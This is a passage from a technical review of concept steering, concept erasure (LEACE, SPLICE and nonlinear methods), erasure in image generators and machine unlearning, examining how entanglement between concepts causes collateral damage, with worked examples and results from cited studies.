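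The effect of steering can also depend on whether the model has been fine-tuned. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social bias in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which an overall bias score can hide. Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates the variation in activations along fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. If they are right, some of the overlap in chat models comes from fine-tuning rather than from correlations in the pretraining text.

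## What does erasing one concept take from the concepts correlated with it?

Erasing one concept can damage another even if the model stores the two along perpendicular directions. Erasure has a stricter goal than steering because nobody should be able to predict the concept from the activation afterwards. If most nurses in the data are women, anyone who can read a person's occupation from an activation can also guess the person's gender. Erasing gender therefore has to remove some of the information about occupation.

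### How linear erasure works

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced an early erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, in 2020. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and repeats both steps until no linear classifier can predict the concept (as described in Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025, *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*).

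This can remove far too much. Suppose an activation has only two entries, g for gender (1 for women, −1 for men) and o for occupation (1 for nurses, −1 for engineers). As in the earlier calculation, both concepts are balanced and their correlation is ρ. The first classifier uses g, and the projection sets g to zero. But o still gives some evidence about gender unless ρ is zero, so the second classifier uses o, and the second projection deletes occupation completely, even if the correlation is weak.

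Real activations have many more dimensions, so the loss is usually less drastic. Still, Holstege and colleagues cite several earlier papers that found that erasure also removed other information, including *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) by Kumar, Tan and Sharma.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) showed in *LEACE* that linear erasure requires every entry of the activation to have zero covariance with the concept's label. This condition is necessary and sufficient to prevent a linear classifier from doing better, on any convex loss (including the usual training objectives), than one that ignores the activation. For a concept with two values, this means that both groups have the same average activation. An eraser therefore has to remove the whole difference of means, including any part that comes from a correlated concept.

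Many edits meet this condition. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new activations:

h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation and W is the whitening matrix. P projects onto the whitened covariance between the activations and the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Belrose and colleagues proved that the same edit is optimal for every distance measure that comes from an inner product.

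For a two-valued concept with difference of means δ, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [ δ · Σ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ) ] δ

So LEACE measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of the best linear probe, and subtracts it along δ.

### A loss without overlap

In the two-entry example, the difference of means for gender is proportional to (1, ρ) and the best readout is (1, 0). LEACE therefore subtracts g × (1, ρ):

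(g, o) → (0, o − ρg)

The original o has a variance of 1. What remains of it, o − ρg, has a variance of 1 − ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Share of women who are nurses | Share of occupation's variance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 19% |

The two axes are perpendicular, so all of this loss comes from the correlation. The loss would be the same at any other angle. If the model represents gender g along w₁ and occupation o along w₂, LEACE leaves (o − ρg)w₂, whatever the angle between w₁ and w₂. When ρ is zero, LEACE leaves occupation unchanged, even if the two directions have a cosine of 0.6.

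When there is noise, the angle between the gender and occupation directions matters again. Removing the gender direction also removes some of the occupation signal, while the noise in the other directions stays. At a cosine of 0.6, this can reduce the strength of the occupation signal relative to the noise by up to 36 per cent, even if the concepts are uncorrelated.

The ρ in this calculation is the correlation in the examples used to fit the eraser, which may differ from the correlation in the model's training text. If a developer fitted the eraser to balanced examples, in which half of the women and half of the men are nurses, LEACE would delete g and leave o alone. But if three quarters of the female biographies in real use are about nurses, and three quarters of the male ones are about engineers, guessing gender from o would still be right 75 per cent of the time. The developer has to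 choose between removing only the model's own representation of gender and making gender unpredictable.

Erasure can also reduce a correlated concept's variance without reducing classification accuracy. At ρ = 0.5, LEACE moves nurses to 0.5 or 1.5 on the occupation axis and engineers to −0.5 or −1.5, so a threshold at zero still separates them perfectly. The smaller values are a problem only if noise obscures them or if later layers depend on values of the original size.

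This may be why LEACE does little damage on natural data. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to predict 28 occupations from biographies, and then erased gender from its last layer. Accuracy fell only from 81.3 to 81.1 per cent, and there was no measurable loss after they refitted the final classifier. However, the erasure also did little to reduce gender bias. The gap between how often the model correctly predicted men's and women's occupations shrank only from 14.2 to 12.1 points before refitting.

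### Keeping the covariance with a second concept

Holstege and colleagues propose a method called SPLICE, also known as SPLINCE, for cases where the correlation is strong. Like LEACE, it removes all covariance between the activations and the erased concept. It also requires the covariance with a second concept, such as occupation, to stay exactly as it was. Among the edits that satisfy both conditions, it picks the one that changes the activations least. For activations with an average of zero, the projection is

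P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

W again whitens the activations. The columns of U span all directions perpendicular to the whitened covariance with gender, so multiplying by Uᵀ removes that covariance. The result must lie in the span of V's columns, which includes the whitened covariance with occupation. The middle factor rescales the result so that the covariance with occupation stays unchanged.

In the two-entry example, the two conditions determine the edit completely:

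(g, o) → (o − ρg) / (1 − ρ²) × (ρ, 1)

At ρ = 0.5, the four kinds of people end up here:

| Person | Before | After LEACE | After SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.67) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.5) | (1, 2) |
| Female engineer | (1, −1) | (0, −1.5) | (−1, −2) |
| Male engineer | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.5) | (−0.33, −0.67) |

After LEACE, nurses average 0.75 on the occupation axis. SPLICE restores this average to its original value of 1. But after either method, a person's value on the axis depends only on o − ρg, so SPLICE adds no information. The correlation between that value and the person's actual occupation is √(1 − ρ²), or 0.87, with both methods.

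Nurses in the original data are more often women, so the gender axis covaries with occupation, and SPLICE preserves that covariance too. It moves male nurses from −1 to 1 on the gender axis, so a later layer that still used this axis to detect gender would classify them as women.

Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes the same predictions after either one, because an invertible map converts one set of activations into the other. SPLICE can therefore help only if nobody refits the classifier, or if the refitting penalises large weights. Using a signal that erasure has shrunk requires larger weights, which the penalty discourages. SPLICE restores the signal's size, so smaller weights are enough.

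They tested the case with a penalty using biographies of professors and non-professors. In the training data, they varied the share of professors who were men, and of non-professors who were women, from 50 to 90 per cent. In the test data, gender and profession were uncorrelated. SPLICE's advantage over LEACE grew with the correlation in the training data and disappeared when the penalty was very small, as expected from the proof.

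At a share of 90 per cent, LEACE left 7 per cent of the covariance between the activations and the professor label, measured by squared length. The two-entry example gives a similar figure of 8 per cent, from the formula (1 − ρ²)² / (1 + ρ²) with ρ = 0.8, which corresponds to a share of 90 per cent. Some of the agreement may be luck, because for SAL, which projects out the difference of means at right angles, the example gives 5 per cent but the measured value was 0.1 per cent. The researchers also fine-tuned BERT on the correlated biographies, so the correlation could have changed the model's geometry as well as the eraser.

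The more relevant case for language models is the one without refitting, since retraining a large model's last layer is often impractical. Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a score for how stereotypically male it is, which is high for "plumber", and a score for how far the word itself indicates a man, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to erase the stereotype and keep the factual gender. The numbers below show by what factor the odds of "he" over "she" rise when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect:

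| Model | Stereotype: original | Stereotype: LEACE | Stereotype: SPLICE | Factual: original | Factual: LEACE | Factual: SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Both methods removed the effect of the stereotype, and SPLICE kept more of the factual effect. But in the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE made the factual effect much stronger than it had been, which shows that preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve a model's behaviour. The formula for the example suggests that this happened because the two scores were uncorrelated in the test professions. In uncorrelated data, SPLICE multiplies the contribution of o by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is more than 1. It also gives g a larger negative contribution than LEACE does. This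 fits the stereotype effects below 1, where the models slightly favoured "she" after stereotypically male professions, somewhat more so with SPLICE.

SPLICE was less reliable on a harder task, in which the models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. It improved accuracy more than the other methods did in two of the three Llama models. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell as the researchers applied SPLICE to more layers.

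### How much can survive complete erasure?

LEACE guarantees erasure only against linear classifiers. In the two-entry example, all four kinds of people have different values after LEACE, so a nonlinear classifier could still identify everyone's gender. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear and might recover gender in the same way. Belrose and colleagues propose applying LEACE at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing, but each application has the same limit.

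*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much can remain if no classifier of any kind can detect the concept. Let X be the original activation, A the concept and Z the activation after erasure. If Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The left side is the information Z keeps about X, in bits. The right side is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know A. The proof assumes that the number of possible activations is finite and that people with different values of A never have the same activation.

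In the example, the limit is 1 bit when gender and occupation are uncorrelated, 0.81 bits at ρ = 0.5 and 0.29 bits at ρ = 0.9. The paper gives a way to reach the limit when the groups' distributions are the same apart from the order of the outcomes. At ρ = 0.5 they are, because 75 per cent of women have one job and 75 per cent of men have the other. One such erasure merges female nurses with male engineers and male nurses with female engineers. It keeps all 0.81 bits, but they show only whether someone's job is typical of their gender, not what the job is.

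A general limit on information can therefore be misleading about a particular concept. For occupation, we can find the highest possible accuracy directly. If the erased activation contains no information about gender, a classifier must label the same share q of women and men as nurses. The true shares are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. In each group, the error rate is at least the difference between q and the true share, so the two error rates add up to at least ρ. Since the groups are the same size, accuracy cannot exceed

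1 − ρ/2

Accuracy is 75 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 55 per cent at ρ = 0.9, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. No method can avoid this loss, and changing the angle between the directions would not help.

Experiments with nonlinear erasure do show much larger losses than LEACE causes. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, developed LEOPARD, which looks for a projection after which the whole distribution of activations is the same for women and men, not just the average. They tested it and two neural-network methods, FaRM and KRaM, on biographies with 28 occupations, then trained nonlinear classifiers on the results:

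| Method | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Correlation explains only part of these losses. The two LEOPARD settings hid gender about equally well, but occupation accuracy differed by 11 points, so the stronger setting must have removed occupation information that it didn't need to remove to hide gender.

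A second dataset supports this. Its tweets are labelled for sentiment and for whether the writer used African-American or Standard American English, with both labels balanced. FaRM and KRaM lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.8 to 73.9 per cent, a far smaller loss than for occupation, as we would expect if correlation matters. But LEOPARD lowered it to about 70 per cent or less in its strongest settings, probably because it had to delete so many dimensions to hide the dialect. The comparison between the datasets is also rough because they used different encoders.

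Partial erasure can be enough to reduce bias. When LEOPARD kept 250 dimensions, occupation accuracy was 70.1 per cent, and the correlation between an occupation's share of women and the model's advantage for women in that occupation fell from 0.84 to 0.13.

### Erasure in image generators

Developers also erase concepts from text-to-image models, for example to stop them from imitating an artist. Most of these methods change the model's weights or add small modules instead of projecting out a direction, so the formulas above do not apply to them. Erasure in these models is still useful for comparing visual similarity and co-occurrence as explanations of collateral damage, because two concepts can look alike but rarely appear together, or often appear together but look different.

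Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, erased concepts from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, using five methods. They then asked for images of other concepts and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to check whether the right thing appeared. These are the shares of recognised images for three of the methods:

| Erased | Requested | Before erasure | UCE | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
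|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| cat | tiger | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| cat | house | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| lock | key | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| sun | moon | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| cup | saucer | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Erasure damages related concepts and spares unrelated ones, but the damage also depends heavily on the method. Receler, which adds small "eraser" layers and trains them against prompts designed to bring the concept back, almost eliminated cats but also removed most tigers. AdvUnlearn removed most cats and left tigers almost untouched. UCE, which edits the weights with a formula, preserved related concepts best on average but still produced recognisable cats in nearly half of the images.

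Erasing one concept with Receler also damaged related ones. On average, recognition fell from 85 to 65 per cent for visually similar concepts, such as cats and tigers, and from 89 to 58 per cent for familiar pairs, such as lock and key. A lock and a key often appear together but don't look much alike, which suggests that visual similarity is not the only cause of the damage. Co-occurrence may be another, but Amara and colleagues did not count how often the words appear together in captions, and some of their familiar pairs, such as pen and pencil, also look alike.

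*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) provides a hint in the other direction. Erasing "cup" reduced recognition of "wine glass" from over 90 per cent to under 50 per cent in every edited model. A cup presumably appears with a saucer more often than with a wine glass, but it looks more like the wine glass. The two studies used different tests and partly different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would need caption counts and a separate measure of visual similarity for each pair.

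*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the damage can also be asymmetric: erasing concept A can affect concept B more than erasing B affects A. As with steering, neither a cosine nor a correlation can explain this on its own, because both are the same in either direction.

One remedy is to list related concepts that the edited model should keep. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added animals such as tigers and panthers to this list, images of the other animals improved. But the more animals they added, the more the cat reappeared.

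Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, tried to separate the target from what it shares with other concepts. Their method, CARE, edits the vectors that carry information from the prompt to the image. An earlier method, AdaVD, removes the component along the target's own vector t. CARE records the vectors of a few concepts to keep, computes their second-moment matrix S, which is large in the directions they use most, and removes the component along

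d = (S + γI)⁻¹ t

I is the identity matrix, and γ controls how strongly the method protects the other concepts. Suppose t is (0.6, 0.8), the target shares the second axis with the concepts to keep, and S is 1 along that axis and 0 along the first. With γ = 0.2, d points along (0.98, 0.22). Before any adjustment for how closely a prompt matches the target, removing t would shift a kept concept at (0, 1) by 0.8, and removing d would shift it by 0.22.

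When Upman and colleagues erased the actor Bruce Lee, images of Tom Cruise changed less than with AdaVD (a distance of 5.9 instead of 13.1 on a standard measure). The edited images also matched Lee's name less closely (18.4 instead of 20.7, down from 30.8 before erasure). The results were worse when they erased Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, since Mickey remained more recognisable than with AdaVD.

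Choosing which concepts to protect involves the same compromise as in language models. With γ at 0.1 or below, CARE barely erased Bruce Lee. Protecting concepts closely related to him also weakened the erasure, because CARE then treated some of his distinguishing features as shared. Upman and colleagues tested cartoon characters, artists and celebrities, whose images have visual features in common, so it is unclear whether CARE would also protect related concepts that look different, such as a key when erasing a lock.

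## Does entanglement make unlearning more damaging?

Unlearning changes a model's weights, so it can affect every text the model processes with those weights. If instructions for growing a pathogen and an ordinary biology lesson produce similar activations, an update that makes the model worse at predicting the instructions will probably make it worse at predicting the lesson too. In most work on unlearning, entanglement means this overlap between the representations of the forget set and the retain set. It concerns whole texts or bodies of knowledge, not the directions of single concepts.

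### How an update spreads

The effect is easiest to see in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as the dot product x · θ of an example's features x and the weights θ. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analysed what happens when gradient ascent makes such a model forget one example x_f, whose correct answer is y_f. Each step moves the weights so that the error on this example grows:

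θ′ = θ + 2η (x_f · θ − y_f) x_f

Here η sets the size of the step. The weights move only along x_f, so the prediction for a retained example x_q changes in proportion to x_q · x_f. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine between them is 0.6, changing the forgotten example's prediction by 1 changes the retained example's prediction by 0.6. If they are perpendicular, the retained example's prediction doesn't change.

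Dolgova and Stich compared the result with a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten example, which is the usual standard for unlearning. With many training examples, the extra squared error on a retained example is approximately

c × (x_q · x_f)²

where c is the same for every retained example. A cosine of 0.6 therefore causes 36 times as much damage as a cosine of 0.1. The sign of the overlap makes no difference, whereas in steering it determines whether a concept becomes stronger or weaker. Perpendicular examples are also safe here, although linear erasure can remove information about a correlated concept even when the directions are perpendicular.

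Many unlearning methods also train on the retain set to limit the damage. Dolgova and Stich analysed one such method in a linear classifier. The method gives the forgotten examples random labels and keeps training on all the retained examples with their true labels. If training continues long enough, the classifier matches one retrained without the forgotten examples on the retained examples. On a new example, the two can still differ, by an amount that depends on its component along the forgotten examples. A retain set may therefore protect the texts it contains without protecting similar texts outside it.

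In a neural network, the update changes the representations as well as the readout. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, prove a related result for this case. Let z_f and z_q be the representations of the forgotten and retained inputs, and let Δ stand for the change that unlearning causes. Then

‖Δz_q‖ ≥ ‖Δz_f‖ − L ‖z_q − z_f‖ ‖Δθ‖

where L limits how differently two inputs can respond to the same change in the weights. An update that moves the forgotten representation must therefore also move every representation close enough to it. But the proof assumes that inputs with similar representations respond similarly to a weight change, which is much of what one would want to show. It also gives a minimum for near neighbours and no maximum for distant ones, so it does not guarantee that distant knowledge is safe.

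### Damage near the forget set

Dolgova and Stich found the predicted pattern in image classifiers. In one experiment, they made a classifier with 100 categories forget half of its training images of couches. The table compares gradient ascent with retraining:

| Accuracy on | Retrained without the images | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| All retained training images | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Retained images of couches | 99.7% | 66.6% |
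| All test images | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| Test images of couches | 49.6% | 31.0% |

The damage to couches barely shows in the overall figures. In general, the more an image's representation resembled those of the forgotten images, the more the unlearned model's prediction differed from the retrained model's.

General benchmarks can hide the same problem in language models. According to *RA²* (2026), an unlearned model may still answer ordinary questions well but become unreliable when a harmless prompt mentions something close to the removed topic.

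In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured how the damage changes with distance from the unlearned topic. They took topics related to biological weapons, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from them, and generated more than 350,000 multiple-choice questions. All eight unlearning methods they tested on Llama-3-8B lowered accuracy most near the target topics, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered further away. The curve differed between methods, but each method produced almost the same curve in different base models, so the choice of method seems to matter more than the choice of model. Entanglement could still be a cause, because models trained on similar text may entangle concepts in similar ways.

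Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, tested whether one can predict the damage before unlearning. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and unlearned each set separately in two models with three methods. These are the results for gradient ascent in Llama-3.1-8B, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

| Text | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Fall in accuracy on a quiz about the passages |
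|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 times | 9.3 points |
| Other passages on the same topic | 3.49 times | 3.6 points |
| Passages on other topics | 2.31 times | 2.9 points |

Gradient ascent had no retain set to limit the damage here. The other two methods did much less damage, raising perplexity by at most 65 per cent even on the forget set, but their damage also decreased with distance.

The best single predictor of damage was the distance between the average text embeddings of the forget set and the evaluated passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, forecasts based only on the relation between these averages had rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60 with the measured damage, depending on the method. Ordinary cosine similarity was a weaker predictor in Ong and colleagues' steering experiments, although that task was different and probably harder. Because the embeddings came from a separate model, these results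 show that damage correlates with similarity in meaning, but not that overlap inside the edited model causes it.

These language-model studies also compare the unlearned model with the original rather than with one retrained without the forget set. Some of the loss near the target may therefore be unavoidable, because two passages on the same topic can contain the same facts. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish this loss from damage caused only by co-occurrence. They suggest that unlearning one researcher could suppress another whose name often appears nearby, even if the two researchers' work is unrelated, but they did not count co-occurrences to test this.

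### Similarity inside the model

Dahal and colleagues made Llama-3-8B forget facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested it on retained facts more than three links away from the forgotten ones. Even at that distance, the model's representations of questions about retained and forgotten facts had an average cosine of 0.55. After unlearning, the model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.85 for the quarter of retained facts least similar to the forgotten ones (average cosine 0.48) and 0.75 for the most similar quarter (average cosine 0.61).

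This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is weak. Dahal and colleagues report these probabilities only for the model after unlearning, so it may have been less sure of the more similar facts even before unlearning. The quarters may also have differed in other ways, such as how well known the facts were.

In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared the model's answers before and after unlearning, which avoids the problem of different starting points. The answers changed more for retained examples whose representations were closer to the forget set. When Xu and colleagues used those examples more often in training, Llama-3-8B's score on knowledge related to the forgotten topics rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while the amount of forgetting hardly changed. Developers can therefore use distance in representation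 space to help choose which knowledge to protect.

*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also treats closely related examples separately. Its method first raises the loss on the forget set while protecting less related examples, then repairs the damage to the related ones without undoing the forgetting. Such remedies work with the entanglement a model already has, so they do not show what would happen if the model were less entangled.

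### Well-connected facts

A fact's connections to other facts can also affect whether unlearning removes it. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) measured these connections by tracking which names appear together in text. They built one network from the Harry Potter books, with 1,296 characters, places and other entities, and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators who served between 2000 and 2010, with 1,550 entities.

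Each question's entanglement score is the sum of the contributions from the names in it. A central figure in the network contributes 1. For any other name, each link between it and the nearest central figure multiplies its contribution by 0.85. For example, a question that mentions one central figure and one character a single link away scores 1.85.

Shah and colleagues correlated this score with how often four models (2.7 to 13 billion parameters) answered correctly. They compared two unlearning methods. One trains the model to continue prompts about the topic with generic text. The other uses gradient ascent on the forget set and penalises changes to the model's output on a retain set.

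| Model | Correlation between entanglement score and recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| After training on generic text | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| After gradient ascent | −0.14 to −0.25 |

The correlation became negative after gradient ascent in all eight combinations of model and topic. Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. The same mechanism would explain the harm to retained knowledge. A simpler possible explanation is that well-connected names appear more often in the forget set, so gradient ascent trains against them more.

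To test for causation, Shah and colleagues rewrote questions to name more or fewer connected entities while still asking for the same fact. In models trained on generic text, raising the score of low-scoring questions increased recall from 11 to 69 per cent. In models trained with gradient ascent, it reduced recall from 13 to 4 per cent. Lowering the score of high-scoring questions reduced recall from 74 to 12 per cent in the generic-text models and increased it from 37 to 62 per cent in the gradient-ascent models.

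These changes are large, but the rewriting altered the prompt, not the model. Naming a particular law instead of "the legislation" gives the model another clue, regardless of how it stores the fact. The starting figures are also puzzling, because after gradient ascent the original high-scoring questions had higher recall than the low-scoring ones (37 against 13 per cent), the reverse of the negative correlation. The study measured recall of facts that the models were supposed to forget, so it does not show whether connected facts in the retain set are damaged more.

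### Changing the forget set

An experiment can vary entanglement by choosing different forget sets for the same model. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, did this with image classifiers. Their entanglement score compares how spread out the forget and retain sets are with how far apart they are:

ES = (V_R + V_F) / ½(D_R + D_F)

V_R is the average squared distance of the retained examples' activations from their group average, and V_F is the same quantity for the forgotten examples. D_R and D_F are the squared distances of the two group averages from the overall average. The score is high when the groups are spread out and their averages are close together. Doubling the distance between the averages without changing the spread reduces the score to a quarter of its value.

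The researchers made forget sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores (about 310, 1,080 and 1,610 in a ten-category classifier) by choosing images at different distances from the overall average. They then measured how closely each unlearned model's accuracy on forgotten, retained and test images matched a retrained model's. Every unlearning method did worse with high entanglement than with low. Methods that assign wrong labels to the forgotten images did particularly badly, perhaps because a wrong label for one image spreads to its neighbours.

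However, the three forget sets contained different images, so they may have differed in other ways besides entanglement. The same study found that most methods also work less well on images the classifier has memorised, such as unusual or mislabelled ones. To rule out such differences, an experiment would have to keep the forget set fixed and change how the model represents it.

### Changing the model

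In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia text of about 3.7 billion tokens. The forget set was the biology text, which made up about 3.7 per cent of the tokens. Articles on the adjacent subjects of medicine, chemistry and earth science formed a separate group, and the retain set contained everything else.

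To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduced as a way to concentrate chosen knowledge in a small part of a model so that developers can remove that part. Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads in every layer for biology, along with 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the layer's other main component. During masked training, an article's topic determined which weights it could change:

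| Articles | Weights reserved for biology | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Updated | Not updated |
| A random tenth of the other articles | Switched off | Updated |
| The remaining articles | Updated | Updated |

One model never used masking. The others used it throughout training or switched to it from ordinary training for the last 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the steps. Wybitul and colleagues did not remove the reserved weights afterwards, and they gave the unlearning methods no information about them.

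They measured entanglement by averaging the final layer's activations over each text and comparing the resulting vectors for biology with those for other topics. They used the score from Zhao and colleagues, as well as maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compare the whole distributions of vectors rather than just their averages and spread. On all three measures, biology became more separate as the share of masked training increased, with the largest change between 40 and 60 per cent. The retained and adjacent articles also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retained articles did.

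The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, especially for words the model predicts confidently, while also training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation trains only on the retain set and pushes the weights away from their original values. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for biology text towards random directions at one layer while keeping those for the retain set in place.

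A method can always do less damage by forgetting less, so Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings per method and compared the models at the same increase in loss on biology, 0.4. This corresponds to a fall of about a third in the typical probability of the correct token. The table shows how much smaller the damage was in the models with at least 60 per cent masked training than in the model without masking:

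| Unlearning method | Damage to retained topics | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times smaller, with overlapping error ranges | Slightly smaller, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear difference |

The results for weighted gradient ascent are the most convincing. The models fell into two groups, with little damage at 60 per cent masking or more and greater damage at 40 per cent or less. Measured entanglement also changed most between 40 and 60 per cent, in line with the damage. Models with more masking also suffered less damage on adjacent topics, which none of the methods used in training.

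The fourfold difference for RMU matters less in practice, because the method did very little damage to retained topics in any model. RMU also did about as little damage to the model with 20 per cent masking as to the least entangled models, although that model's measured entanglement was much higher. The researchers measured entanglement at the last layer, while RMU changes layers in the first half of the model, so the measurements may not reflect the overlap that matters for RMU.

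The effect for weight divergence regularisation may instead be small because this method never trains on biology directly. The damage it does may therefore depend less on how much biology overlaps with other topics.

### Entanglement or the location of knowledge?

This is the closest experiment so far to a causal test of entanglement in unlearning, because the texts and unlearning methods were the same for every model. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models. The most obvious is where they store knowledge. Masking is designed to put biology knowledge into a few reserved weights, and unlearning might do less damage simply because it can change those weights and leave the rest alone. A model could in principle store biology in separate weights and still produce similar activations for biology and other topics. Comparing such a model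 with these six would help separate the two explanations.

The comparison also uses only one trained model for each level of masking. The researchers repeated the unlearning with five random seeds, but this does not show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models. The models had different losses before unlearning, so raising the loss by 0.4 may not have removed the same amount of knowledge from each.

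Even if reduced entanglement caused the improvement, that wouldn't show that the angle between two concept directions predicts the damage. The measures compare whole domains, and two domains can become more separate while still sharing many concepts. For example, texts about animals and texts about buildings might lie far apart even if the model represents "large" along the same direction in both. Unlearning facts about large animals could then still affect the model's predictions about large buildings.

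All six models were also trained on the same articles, so biology occurred with medicine, chemistry and other subjects equally often in each model's training data. Yet the models differed in how separately they represented biology. The training procedure therefore affects entanglement, and correlations in the text do not determine it alone. The proposed experiment with different shares of female nurses could show how much the correlations contribute, if researchers also applied the same unlearning method to each model.
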